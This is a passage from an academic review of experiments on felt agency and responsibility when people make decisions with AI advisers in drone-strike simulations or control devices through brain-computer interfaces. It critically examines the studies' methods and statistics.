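Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, tested 31 third- and fourth-year cadets, who knew the basics of the law of armed conflict. They saw a grid of 2,500 cells that stood for a radar display. A hundred grey cells each represented ten allied soldiers, and on two-thirds of trials a white cell marked an enemy. Cadets pressed one arrow key to attack and another to hold fire. According to the instructions, an enemy left alone would kill five allies. An attack would kill the enemy but might also kill allies within five cells, with a probability falling from 50 per cent in the nearest cells to 10 per cent in the furthest.

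There were three types of trial. Some had no enemy, and others had an enemy with no allies nearby, so the right choice was obvious. In the "moral" trials, 10, 20 or 30 allies stood within the danger zone. Each cadet completed three blocks of 45 trials, with 15 of each type per block.

The blocks differed in how much the software helped. With basic support, clicking on the enemy drew a blue outline around the danger zone. A second version added a coloured scale showing the risk to allies. A third had the outline and a recommendation on whether to attack. The software recommended whichever choice had the lower expected losses, but the cadets didn't know this rule.

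Cadets confirmed each choice with another keypress, heard a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and estimated the delay on a scale from 0 to 1,000 milliseconds. After each block, they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely). In every block, the cadet alone decided whether to attack, so both measures concern felt agency.

| Support | Choices with the lowest expected losses, all trials | Average responsibility rating |
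|---|---|---|
| Danger zone only | 94.1% | 84 |
| Danger zone and risk scale | 92.6% | 72 |
| Danger zone and recommendation | 95.8% | 59 |

Responsibility ratings were significantly lower with either form of extra support than with the danger zone alone. Interval estimates didn't change significantly with the level of support (*p* = 0.495). Salatino and colleagues had expected both measures to show a loss of agency, and they suggest that the three levels of support may have been too similar to affect the implicit measure, interval estimates.

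Binding may also have stayed the same because the software never came between the keypress and the tone. At every level of support, the same press produced the same tone after the same range of delays, so if binding depends on a causal link, there was no reason to expect a change. The press that started the interval also only confirmed a decision the cadets had already made. The rating, however, was about the decision itself, which was what the software influenced. In the ONERA flight simulator, by contrast, higher levels of automation left people with less to do, and their interval estimates did change.

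The fall from 84 to 72 is odd, because the risk scale didn't recommend anything. It showed cadets what their attack might do, and on most accounts of moral responsibility, people who know the likely consequences of an act are more responsible for it. The cadets may have felt they shared the work of assessing the risk with the machine. They may also have noticed that the blocks differed and adjusted their ratings to match, as Wen and colleagues warn. Even with a recommendation, the average rating was 59 on a scale whose midpoint is zero, so cadets still felt largely responsible.

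### How much the advice changed decisions

Salatino and colleagues also expected cadets to attack more often with more support. The attack rate on moral trials was 54 per cent, and support had no significant effect on attacks. But this measure could hardly have detected any influence. The expected loss from an attack is

expected allied deaths = allies at risk × probability that they die

With 20 allies at a risk of 30 per cent, an attack leads to six deaths on average, while holding fire leads to five. The moral trials used 15 combinations of numbers and probabilities. Attacking has the lower expected loss in seven, holding fire in another seven, and the two are equal in one. A cadet who obeyed every recommendation would therefore attack on about half of these trials, and so would one who ignored the software, calculated the expected losses and chose the lower.

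The share of lowest-loss choices is a better measure. It was significantly higher with a recommendation than with the risk scale, but not significantly higher than with the danger zone alone, so the evidence that the advice improved decisions is weak. The software also never recommended the choice with the higher expected loss, so the experiment couldn't show whether cadets would overrule bad advice.

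The dilemma also had rather little emotional weight. It involved no civilians, and both options put allied soldiers at risk, so a cadet could treat it as a calculation. Salatino and colleagues acknowledge that the display was schematic and that cadets never learned how many people had died.

### An aggressive AI and a conservative one

The same four researchers followed this with *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025). Cadets again played drone operators who weighed the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage, and moral trials again alternated with two kinds of trial that posed no moral problem. The cadets completed one block without an AI, one with an "aggressive" AI, and one with a "conservative" AI. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the moral trials.

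Implicit agency was significantly higher in the moral trials than in the others. Explicit responsibility was lower with both AIs than without one. The implicit result compares hard decisions with easy ones, while the explicit result compares decisions made with an AI and decisions made alone. Because the comparisons differ, the two findings don't show that advice strengthens the feeling of agency while weakening the judgement of it. A single sense of agency could produce both results if it increases when a choice is hard and decreases when people have help.

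The lower responsibility ratings are easier to interpret. Ratings fell both with the AI that urged attack and with the conservative one, so cadets seem to have shared responsibility with the machine whatever it favoured. An AI that urges attack might give people an excuse for the harm they do, but that would not explain the drop with the conservative AI.

The implicit result is less secure, because the radar experiment produced the opposite. Cadets underestimated the delay by 119 milliseconds in moral trials and by about 146 milliseconds in the others, which implies a weaker sense of agency in the moral trials. Salatino and colleagues had predicted the reverse, because a moral context increased the sense of agency in a 2011 experiment by Moretto and colleagues. To explain their result, Salatino and colleagues suggested that cadets distanced themselves from an act that might kill their own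 side.

They also reported a flaw in their script, which used each delay equally often within a block but not within each type of trial. If moral trials got more of the 800-millisecond delays, this alone would have made cadets' estimates longer on those trials. If the script shuffled the delays separately for each cadet, chance would typically produce a difference of only about 10 milliseconds in the group averages, compared with the observed 27 or 28. If all the cadets received the same order, though, the imbalance wouldn't average out and could easily be large enough to explain the result.

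Moral trials also took longer. In the radar experiment, cadets took 4.6 seconds to respond to them, compared with 2.3 seconds when an attack was safe and 2.8 when there was no enemy. Someone still thinking about a difficult decision may judge a short delay differently from someone who has just made an easy one. Two similar tasks gave opposite results, so it isn't clear whether moral difficulty strengthens binding, weakens it or only disturbs the perception of time. Actual control doesn't explain either result, because the cadet's keypress determined the outcome in both hard and easy trials.

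### Four seconds to decide

Operators in combat may have little time to consider advice. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide on a drone strike, with and without a recommendation. The scenarios now included civilians and infrastructure, and a picture showed the outcome of each decision. After every trial, participants rated their responsibility on the same scale from −100 to 100. The researchers collected no interval estimates.

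The average rating was 69 with the AI and 75 without it. This 6-point drop is much smaller than the 25-point drop in the radar experiment, where cadets gave one rating for a whole block. Asking once per block may have exaggerated the effect there, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

Ratings were also slightly lower when participants had 4 seconds to decide (71) than when they had 15 (73), and much of the difference came from the moral trials. Salatino and colleagues take this as support for the idea that time pressure makes people rely too heavily on machines. But the averages combine trials with and without the AI, so people may simply feel less responsible for hurried decisions. The paper doesn't report how often participants followed the advice, and trial type is the only factor it reports as affecting their decisions.

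An experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), described in the same paper, provides better evidence on reliance. Participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. They caught fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25. Responsibility ratings would not show this decline in people's ability to correct the machine.

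### An artificial partner that could act

In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) found that implicit and explicit measures of agency moved in opposite directions on the same comparison, the result needed to show that the measures conflict. They studied "interfered agency", the loss of control people report feeling when someone else is present who might do the job. In two online experiments, participants worked on a shared task either alone or with a virtual agent. According to PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, the agent was named Bobby and the second experiment had 102 participants.

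In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, participants rated their control lower with the agent but judged the time between their action and its outcome to be shorter, an effect called temporal binding. Such results are usually read as a loss of explicit agency and a gain in implicit agency. The paper attributes both changes to the agent's apparent ability to act, because its presence alone didn't produce them. It interprets the ratings as a conscious attribution of responsibility, and binding as the strength of the mental link between an action and its effect.

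The lower ratings fit Wegner's theory, because a partner who can act is another possible cause. The effect doesn't seem to depend on the partner being a machine. *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a doctoral thesis from the University of East Anglia, where Le and colleagues also work, describes three experiments in which participants believed they were working with a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer. Participants reported less control over their actions with any of the three.

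The stronger binding is harder to explain. People who expect a partner to act at any moment may pay more attention to their own keypress and so know more precisely when they made it. On the account that Gutzeit and colleagues favour, this would shift the perceived time of the outcome towards the press without any increase in agency. If the agent really could have acted, participants had less actual control over whether the outcome occurred, so the ratings changed in the direction expected but the interval judgements changed in the opposite direction.

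The result also differs from those of the two earlier experiments with computer partners: the one Limerick and colleagues describe and the one in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*. A shorter interval estimate therefore has no settled interpretation when the other party is a machine.

In the radar experiment, the software could only advise, and binding stayed the same at every level of support. Perhaps a machine affects people's time judgements only when it might act itself.

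### When the system permits only one action

Some systems go beyond advice and block choices they classify as unsafe. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested this with 274 people recruited online, who oversaw an autonomous delivery drone. Each participant watched ten videos of flights in which something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Six possible actions then appeared. Depending on the participant's group, the system left all six, four, two or only one available and greyed out the rest. Participants had seven seconds to pick an available action or reject them all.

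The correct action was available in each of the first nine flights, but every action in the tenth led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, their own moral responsibility, how much they had caused the outcome and how well they had understood the situation. All three ratings are explicit measures of felt agency or closely related beliefs.

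People permitted only one action felt less responsible than those permitted two, four or six, and these three groups gave similar ratings. The effect was large. Judging by the test statistic, the number of permitted actions accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in the ranked ratings. Perceived causation and knowledge also varied with the number of actions, though knowledge varied much less.

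Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove ineffective options without reducing felt responsibility, provided that a meaningful choice remains. The last flight is a problem for this conclusion. No available action could have saved the drone, yet people with two or more buttons felt more responsible. They could choose only between actions that all failed, which is close to the "pseudo-choice" that Faas and colleagues warn designers against.

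Earlier mistakes might also explain the ratings. Participants with one permitted action made better decisions in the first nine flights, because they could go wrong only by rejecting the action or running out of time. The other three groups made more errors, at similar rates. Responsibility ratings followed the same pattern: the group with one permitted action differed from the other three, which were similar. People who had already crashed a drone through their own bad choice may have felt responsible for that crash, whatever they thought about the final flight.

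The groups differed less in how responsible they considered the AI. According to the abstract, these judgments didn't change between conditions, but the results include a significant difference between people with one permitted action and people with six. Judgments of the developer's responsibility didn't vary significantly. So although people with no choice felt less responsible themselves, they didn't clearly hold the AI or its developer more responsible.

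Participants with one permitted action retained some actual control, because they could reject it. They did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions, and in the first nine flights rejecting it would have been a mistake, because it was the only safe action. An overseer in this position, much like someone acting under orders, can refuse but can't choose a better course.

### Orders and military training

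In 2016, Caspar, Christensen, Cleeremans and Haggard published an experiment on whether orders reduce the sense of agency. Two volunteers acted as agent and "victim". In one condition, the agent chose freely whether to give the victim a painful electric shock in return for extra money. In the other, the experimenter told the agent whether to give the shock. Every keypress produced a tone, with or without a shock, and agents estimated the delay between the keypress and the tone. They gave longer estimates when following orders, which the researchers interpreted as a weaker sense of agency.

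All those volunteers were civilians. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with soldiers in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*. They converted interval estimates to *z*-scores, so a lower score means a shorter estimate for that person. Their first study compared civilian students with junior cadets. The second compared junior cadets, senior cadets training as officers, and privates.

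| Group | People | Average score when choosing freely | Effect of orders on interval estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian students | 39 | −0.17 | Longer (*d* = 0.61) |
| Junior cadets, first study | 38 | −0.03 | No significant difference |
| Senior cadets | 30 | −0.13 | Longer (*d* = 0.60) |
| Privates | 27 | −0.01 | No significant difference |

The 28 junior cadets in the second study also showed no significant effect of orders. In the first study, the cadets' data were about four times as likely if orders had no effect as if they had one, according to the Bayes factor. Whether an officer or a civilian gave the orders didn't matter.

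Caspar and colleagues conclude that working in a strict hierarchy reduces the sense of agency even when people can choose freely, and that officer training may restore it. They checked whether the army keeps the people with the strongest sense of agency. Among the junior cadets, those who stayed had shown less agency than those who left, so selection probably doesn't explain the seniors' results. However, the studies compared different people and didn't follow anyone through training.

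The *z*-scores also limit what one can conclude, because anyone who gives the same estimates in both conditions scores near zero in both. Orders changed the civilians' estimates but not the junior cadets', and the scores can't show whether the cadets feel little agency even when they choose or feel agency even when they obey.

In electrical recordings from the brain, the N1 wave after the tone was smaller under orders in both civilians and junior cadets, even though only the civilians' interval estimates changed. Caspar and colleagues interpret a larger N1 as fuller processing of the outcome, and hence as a sign of agency. The studies that Wen and colleagues cite link a smaller N1 to agency, so the direction of the effect is as uncertain here as it is for interval estimates with machine partners.

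These differences between groups would be a problem for any common pass mark, because everyone in these studies had the same choice and pressed keys that had the same effect. Suppose an army accepted operators only if their score when choosing freely was at least as strong as the average civilian's. Civilians and junior cadets differed by *d* = 0.66, so if scores are normally distributed, about three in four junior cadets would fail. A pass mark based on senior cadets would exclude a similar share of privates.

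Comparing each operator with their own baseline would avoid that unfairness but could miss a loss of control. Junior cadets and privates gave similar estimates whether they chose freely or followed orders, so the comparison would show no drop even though the experimenter had taken over the decision. This also makes it hard to interpret the lack of change in the cadets' interval estimates at the radar screen. If direct orders don't alter some cadets' estimates, a computer's recommendation is unlikely to.

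Refusing an order may also reduce the implicit sense of agency. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* compared civilians with officer cadets in a brain scanner and found that the cadets had a lower implicit sense of agency when they disobeyed, even when they did so to help someone. Overruling a machine differs from disobeying a superior, but if the two feel alike to an officer, the measure could fall while the officer is exercising control.

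### Field studies of military advisers

Field research on military AI advisers has focused on what people decide. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) followed 62 United States cadets through three months of command exercises in a strategy course. An adviser helped them gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person with the same duties for the other 21.

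At the end, the cadets answered a written dilemma about a war three times. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians (about six million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers (about four million deaths). The cadets answered first without advice, then after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and finally after it recommended minimising civilian deaths.

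| Adviser | Changed after the first advice | Of those, changed again after the opposite advice |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 of 21 | 10 of 10 |
| Robot | 20 of 41 | 18 of 20 |

Robots and people were about equally persuasive. Of the 30 cadets who changed their minds the first time, just over half ended with their original answer and the rest settled on a new one. In their written explanations, cadets mentioned outcomes, duties to protect people, personal values and trust in their teammate.

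Tossell and colleagues didn't measure the sense of agency. Cadets who wrote that they trusted their teammate gave a reason, but didn't say whether the decision felt like their own. The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some of the changes in answers might have come from being asked again. The three months of teamwork took place in a realistic command centre, but the dilemma was presented in a questionnaire.

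*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two preregistered laboratory simulations of drone warfare in which an AI agent gave random advice. Participants judged whether an ambiguous image contained enemies or civilians, received the agent's opinion, and could then repeat or reverse their judgement before deciding whether to launch a missile. They didn't know that the agent's opinions were random. Because these opinions contained no information about the image, the rate at which participants followed them is a cleaner measure of the machine's influence on their choices than it would be with informative advice.

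The experimenters asked participants how confident they were in each judgement, which is different from asking how much control they felt. A responsibility rating after every missile decision would have taken a few seconds per trial and shown whether people who reverse their judgement on a random agent's advice feel less responsible for the launch than people who keep theirs.

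## Brain-computer interface experiments with healthy volunteers

Cadets in the drone simulations pressed the key themselves, however much the advice swayed them, but users of a brain-computer interface (BCI) don't press anything. Healthy volunteers can control a BCI through electrodes on the scalp and also do the same task by hand, so researchers can test whether the sense of agency requires body movement.

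### How a motor-imagery interface works

When someone imagines moving a hand, the mu and beta rhythms weaken, mostly on the side of the brain opposite that hand, and a motor-imagery BCI detects this change. In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) used such a BCI to let volunteers press a key with a robotic hand.

Each round of training took two and a half minutes. For three seconds, volunteers looked at a cross and tried to think of nothing. Those who found this difficult could picture a blue sky, and some came up with their own images, such as a banana on a table. Then a red arrow appeared for three seconds, and they imagined moving their right hand, trying to feel the movement as well as see it. After 20 repetitions, the computer searched for the combinations of electrodes that best separated the two states and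 calculated a score:

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *b*

Each *f* is the signal strength in one frequency band for one combination of electrodes. The computer sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that imagery tends to give a positive score and rest a negative one. In later rounds, the decoder classified new brain activity as it came in. Its accuracy is the percentage of correct predictions, and guessing gives 50 per cent. Volunteers with poor results trained for up to six rounds. Caspar and colleagues kept volunteers in the study even if their decoders did no better than guessing, to see how differences in control affected the other measures.

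A decoder can move the hand when the user has imagined nothing, or leave it still when the user has imagined a movement. False alarms add up while the user waits. This decoder made ten predictions a second. If one in a hundred were a false alarm, and each were independent of the last, the chance of at least one unwanted press in five seconds would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

Caspar and colleagues therefore set the threshold for moving the hand as high as it would go. The hand made fewer unwanted presses but failed to respond more often. Volunteers answered questions only after a press, so a failed attempt just made them wait longer.

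The robotic finger moved about 110 milliseconds after the decoder detected the imagery. Caspar and colleagues consider this delay too short to matter, citing *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015), which found that delays of less than a second didn't affect felt agency. But the 110 milliseconds don't include the time the decoder needed to detect the imagery, and on some trials volunteers imagined the movement for a long and unknown time before the hand responded.

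### A robotic hand compared with a real one

In their first study, Caspar and colleagues analysed data from 27 people. Each first pressed a key 60 times with their right index finger, whenever they liked. A tone followed each press after one of three delays, and they estimated the delay on a scale from 1 to 1,000 milliseconds. After training the decoder, they did the same task with the robotic hand while keeping their own hand relaxed. Forearm electrodes detected muscle activity before only about 2 of the 60 robotic presses, and the researchers discarded those trials. After each robotic press, volunteers also rated from 0 to 10 to what extent the hand had moved according to their own will. The delay estimates and the ratings both measure felt agency.

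Interval estimates didn't differ overall between the two hands. The Bayes factor of 0.207 means the data were about five times as likely if the hands didn't differ as if they did. Caspar and colleagues conclude that losing feedback from muscles and joints did not impair the implicit sense of agency.

The overall result hides two differences in opposite directions. At the shortest delay, 100 milliseconds, estimates averaged 210 milliseconds after a press with the real hand and 290 after a press with the robotic one. At the longest delay, they averaged 624 and 541. These differences, of 80 and 83 milliseconds, almost cancel out. (The paper gives the two longer delays as 500 and 900 milliseconds in its methods and as 400 and 700 in its analysis.)

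Caspar and colleagues suggest that different mechanisms may produce agency over biological and non-biological movements. A simpler explanation is that people judged the delays less precisely with the robotic hand. Between the shortest and longest delays, their estimates rose by 414 milliseconds with the real hand but by only 251 with the robotic one. People's estimates tend to drift towards the middle of the range, and more so when they are uncertain. Tiredness or distraction could produce this pattern without any change in agency.

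### What the comparison leaves undecided

Equal estimates show that the BCI preserved the sense of agency only if participants would have given longer estimates without any agency. Checking this required a passive condition, such as one in which the robotic hand pressed the key by itself at random times. Caspar and colleagues left this out because the task was already long and tiring. They acknowledge that they therefore can't say how strong the sense of agency over the BCI was, but they still conclude that BCIs are unlikely to harm it.

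The omission matters because a machine's press may also shorten the perceived interval, as Buehner's experiments with a mechanical lever suggest. Here, the robotic hand's press caused the tone on every trial, whatever made the hand move. If causation alone produces binding, volunteers would have given the same estimates even if the hand had moved independently of their brain activity.

The interval that volunteers judged, from the press to the tone, also began too late to capture anything the decoder did, because the decoder had finished before the press. A false alarm therefore led to the same press and tone as a correct response. The radar experiment with Belgian cadets had a similar weakness.

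The results are also uncertain because everyone used their own hand first and the robotic hand later, after the decoder training. On a scale from 0 to 10, their mental fatigue averaged 1.4 before the first task, 3.3 before the second and 6.1 at the end. Caspar and colleagues note that fatigue and effort have altered the sense of agency in other experiments. Practice at estimating delays may also have changed the volunteers' answers. Fatigue or practice could have hidden a real difference between the hands, and half the volunteers would have had to start with the robotic hand to rule this out.

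Volunteers rated only their control over the robotic hand, so the study has no explicit comparison with ordinary movement. Their ratings rose with the decoder's accuracy in training (correlation 0.44), although nobody had told them their scores. Accuracy accounted for about 19 per cent of the variance in the ratings.

This is the study's best evidence that volunteers felt more in control when they had more control. But accuracy in training is only an indirect measure of control during the task, because the experimenters had no record of when volunteers meant to press. Some volunteers may also have given low ratings because they correctly noticed that the hand had moved at the wrong moment, which is more a judgement about an event than a feeling.

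### Felt control and judged time over two days

In the second study, 30 new volunteers trained for five rounds on each of two days and used only the robotic hand. They also rated how difficult it was to make the hand move. The decoder's accuracy averaged 59.5 per cent on the first day and 61.7 per cent on the second, about a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect performance. The task tired volunteers less on the second day, but how much control they felt and their interval estimates didn't change significantly.

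A programming error had lengthened the delays for the first four people, so the analysis of interval estimates covers the other 26. Estimates were slightly shorter on trials with higher control ratings, with a rank correlation of −0.106. Caspar and colleagues take this as evidence that more felt control goes with a stronger implicit sense of agency. However, the squared correlation shows that the ratings accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in the ranked estimates. The correlation for difficulty was 0.061, which corresponds to about 0.4 per cent of the variation. Both correlations were highly significant only because the analysis included more than 3,000 trials.

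Those trials weren't independent, since each person contributed about 120. If people who gave high control ratings also tended to give smaller estimates, the pooled trials would show a correlation even if nobody's estimates varied with their own ratings. In the first study, which had about half as many trials, Caspar and colleagues found no significant trial-by-trial relationship.

The estimates also tracked the actual delays poorly. They averaged 443, 529 and 575 milliseconds for delays of 100, 400 and 700 milliseconds, so a 600-millisecond increase in the delay raised the average estimate by only 132 milliseconds. This much noise could hide a stronger relationship between judged time and felt control. Even so, someone monitoring a BCI user could learn almost nothing from a single estimate about how much control the user felt.

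Felt control was more closely related to how people saw the robotic hand. On a questionnaire after each session, volunteers who had felt more control agreed more strongly that the hand was part of their body (a correlation of 0.45). Caspar and colleagues expect this to matter for people who use prosthetic limbs. They also caution that volunteers who thought they controlled the hand well may simply have inferred that they should rate it highly on everything else.

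### When the cursor moves the right way by mistake

Evans and colleagues separated the decoder's output from what the user saw. They tested 15 people, who imagined clasping their left or right hand to move a cursor towards the edge of a screen. An arrow showed which way to move it. Volunteers took part only if their decoder had classified more than 75 per cent of moments correctly in training, so they had considerably more control than most of the people with the robotic hand.

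On each trial, the computer could delay the decoder's output, reverse it or do both:

cursor velocity at time *t* = ± decoded velocity at time (*t* − delay)

The delay ranged from zero to 3.75 seconds. To measure felt agency, Evans and colleagues asked volunteers after the trial whether they had felt in control of the cursor, yes or no. As a separate measure of control, they recorded the proportion of time that the decoder's output matched the arrow, regardless of where the cursor had gone.

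Discrepancies between the decoded activity and the cursor generally reduced felt agency, as the comparator model predicts. However, reversing the cursor can also correct a badly controlled movement. If the arrow points left but the decoder reads "left" only 40 per cent of the time, the ordinary cursor moves left for 40 per cent of the trial and the reversed one for 60 per cent. Evans and colleagues report that when a discrepancy corrected a movement in this way, felt agency could be high and could even increase with the size of the discrepancy.

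In those cases, people felt in control of a cursor that did the opposite of what their brain activity had commanded. The result fits the pen-stroke and dot experiments, where apparent success also raised ratings. Inattention to the body explains this result less well, because a motionless BCI user has no bodily feedback that could contradict the screen. Evans and colleagues conclude that vision dominates when such feedback is missing.

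The sample was small, and a yes-or-no answer about control may partly reflect whether the cursor went where the arrow pointed. People also seem to have some knowledge of their control that doesn't come from the screen. Caspar and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Schurger and others, including two other researchers from the cursor experiment, which found that people judge their control of a BCI well even without feedback during the task. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) found that alpha rhythms in motor areas, measured before movement began, correlated with healthy BCI users' agency ratings. Vision evidently can override this information but isn't the only source of felt agency.

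### Imagining a movement or looking at a light

Some BCIs use responses to flickering lights instead of imagined movement. When someone looks at a light that flickers 7.5 times a second, their visual cortex responds at the same rate, and a decoder can identify which of several lights they are looking at. In *Agency and responsibility over virtual movements controlled through different paradigms*, Nierula, Spanlang and colleagues compared this visually evoked control with motor imagery.

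Forty women completed the experiment, and the analysis covers the 29 whose accuracy reached 75 per cent. They wore a headset that showed a virtual body in place of their own. At the start of each condition, the virtual right arm copied their real arm for a minute to make it feel like theirs. They then kept still while two flickering buttons appeared on a virtual table and an arrow pointed to one of them. Depending on the condition, they imagined pressing the button, looked at it or simply watched. The virtual arm reached for the button only if the decoder detected the right signal in the first two conditions, but reached every time in the third.

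Four times in each condition, an object such as a vase or a coffee cup fell off the table and broke. The arm knocked it over three times and, as a check, did not touch it the fourth time. Participants rated how responsible they felt.

| Condition | What made the arm move | Felt agency over the arm | Felt responsibility for the breakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery | Decoded imagery of an arm movement | Highest | Highest |
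| Visually evoked control | Decoded response to the flickering button | In between | No higher than when observing |
| Observation | The program alone | Lowest | Lower than with motor imagery |

Nobody could foresee or prevent the breakages, so participants had no real control over them in any condition. But with either interface, the arm moved only because the participant had triggered it, so the participant helped cause the accident. Participants who triggered the arm by looking contributed just as much as those who used imagery, yet they felt no more responsible than when they only watched.

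Participants' felt agency over the arm itself also did not match their causal influence on it. The imagery decoder detected only that a participant was imagining an arm movement, and the program supplied the target. Visually evoked control required a response to the specific button the arrow indicated. If anything, the visual signal gave the computer more information about the movement, but participants felt less agency when they used it.

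Nierula and colleagues propose that people feel responsible only if the brain forms a motor plan. They found that stronger activity in sensorimotor areas went with higher ratings of agency and responsibility. Across the three conditions, this is almost inevitable because imagining a movement activates those areas and also produced the highest ratings. Within each condition, which is the more informative comparison, sensorimotor activity was unrelated to felt agency and was related to felt responsibility only when participants imagined a movement. This analysis included 18 people.

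Another explanation, based on Wegner's theory, is that the thought of pressing a button resembles the movement that follows, while looking at a light doesn't. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by having people imagine a foot movement to move the virtual arm, so that they still form a motor plan, but for a different limb.

Because Nierula and colleagues collected only ratings, their experiment doesn't show whether visually evoked control affects intentional binding. Le Bars, Balp and colleagues (2021), in *How does it feel to act through a Brain-Computer Interface*, proposed to measure binding with such an interface. This would usefully complement work with the robotic hand, since users would neither move nor imagine moving.

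### Interfaces that decode nothing

A fake BCI is the simplest way to test whether people can feel agency over an interface they don't control. In 2010, Lynn, Berger, Riddle and Morsella told volunteers that an interface would let them move a line on a screen by intending it to move, but the movements were prerecorded. According to *Tracking the Sense of Agency in BCI Applications* (van Acken, 2012), participants still reported that they had deliberately caused the line to move. The experimenters apparently recorded no brain activity, so they couldn't check whether participants had been trying to move it.

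van Acken, a student at Radboud University in the Netherlands, adapted Wegner's mirror experiment for a bachelor's thesis. Six students wore a real electrode cap and believed that they were controlling a virtual hand through imagined movement. A voice said "okay" or "thumbs-up", and the hand made the gesture either 2.5 or 5.5 seconds later. Every movement came from a prepared animation. In each session of 60 trials, the hand made the wrong gesture six times, to imitate the errors of a real interface.

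Felt agency averaged 5.0 on a seven-point scale with the shorter gap and 4.3 with the longer one. People who heard instructions in the mirror experiment averaged 3.0. Van Acken suggests that the fake BCI produced higher ratings because it seemed like a tool, whereas participants in the mirror experiment knew that another person was standing behind them. The mirror participants had also done nothing to move the arms, while the students were performing a mental task.

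Some students blamed themselves for errors in the animation. One said, "I think I did something wrong a few times", and reported thinking of the left hand when the virtual hand made the wrong sign. Four of the six believed they had been in control. Another had slight doubts, because almost dozing off hadn't made the hand perform any worse. The sixth claimed to have seen through the trick. Van Acken suspected that this student was saving face, but the student had given the lowest agency score in the experiment, a 3.

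With six participants, the results are only suggestive, and van Acken withdrew the thesis's significance tests because the data didn't meet the tests' assumptions. The comparison with the mirror experiment is particularly uncertain. In another Radboud thesis from 2012, Beursken used a similar fake BCI and found lower average ratings than van Acken did. The two set-ups differed in the number of virtual hands, in whether participants could reread the instructions and in whether they saw live recordings from their electrodes beforehand. If these differences can affect the ratings, similar ones could also explain some of the gap between the fake BCI and mirror ratings.

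Beursken's main result is that participants gave higher ratings of agency when the movement they imagined matched the one they saw virtual hands make, although they didn't control the hands in either condition. In one condition, imagining a right-hand movement appeared to raise the right virtual hand. In the other, it appeared to make both hands give the "okay" sign. Since both conditions asked for motor imagery, this supports the idea that people feel less agency over an arm they move by looking at a light partly because the thought doesn't resemble the movement. *Synchronous motor imagery and visual feedback of finger movement* reports that people can feel agency over a rubber hand if they imagine a finger movement while they see the hand make it.

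Caspar and colleagues cite a 2014 chapter by Vlek, van Acken, Beursken and colleagues on BCI users' judgements of agency as suggesting that agency over a BCI can be illusory. They reply that their own results indicate otherwise, because felt control rose with decoder accuracy. But the two findings are compatible, since ratings can rise with decoder accuracy and still be well above zero for people with no decoder at all. A high rating from one user therefore doesn't show that the interface works, even if a group's average rating rises with accuracy.

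Designers may still want users to feel more in control. In *Mine Works Better*, Ziadeh, Gulyas and colleagues (2021) studied whether a virtual hand that feels like the user's own could strengthen the sense of agency and so reduce frustration with BCIs for stroke rehabilitation. van Acken speculates that users who feel more agency might produce clearer brain signals. If so, a feeling of control that is false at first could help them gain some actual control. The six students' recordings were too few to test this.

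### Software that completes the movement

Because decoders make so many errors, some engineers let software do part of the work. In a shared-control BCI, the software estimates what the user is trying to do and helps to bring it about. One simple method is to blend two commands:

movement = (1 − α) × decoded command + α × software's command

Here α is the software's share. If α is 0.7 and the two commands are equally fast but point in opposite directions, the device moves in the software's direction at 40 per cent of full speed. Whenever α is above 0.5, the user can't reverse the device unless the software changes its estimate of the goal.

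Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, combined a scalp-electrode BCI with an AI copilot. With the copilot, a participant with paralysis hit targets with a cursor at 3.9 times the previous rate. The participant also used a robotic arm to move blocks, which had been impossible without the copilot. These performance gains don't show whether the participant felt that the movements were his or her own.

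A copilot can give the user more actual control over the outcome but less over the arm's path. If it correctly infers which block the user wants, the outcome depends more reliably on the user's choice than it would with an inaccurate decoder. The hit rate alone doesn't show whether the copilot followed the user's choice or would have picked the same target anyway.

The philosopher Pim Haselager, whom van Acken quotes, describes how this could go wrong. Fred is driving a heavy BCI-controlled wheelchair and hits Ken, seriously injuring him. Fred wanted to go in that direction, but either he failed to produce the right brain activity or the decoder misread it. The wheelchair's software took over without his knowledge and steered according to its estimate of what he wanted. Fred may feel that he drove into Ken, although the software was steering.

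The dot and joystick experiments make Fred's mistake plausible, because participants could lose much of their control without feeling it. BCI users may be even slower to notice help, because they are used to a device that doesn't do quite what they intend.

With both the robotic hand and the virtual arm, the user only triggered the movement, and a program determined the path of the finger or arm. Neither experiment varied how much the program contributed. To test felt agency with a copilot, researchers could vary its share of the movement and sometimes ask users to switch targets halfway. They could measure actual control by recording whether the device followed the switch, and have users rate their sense of agency after each trial to see whether they noticed when it didn't.

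## Studies of patients with implanted interfaces

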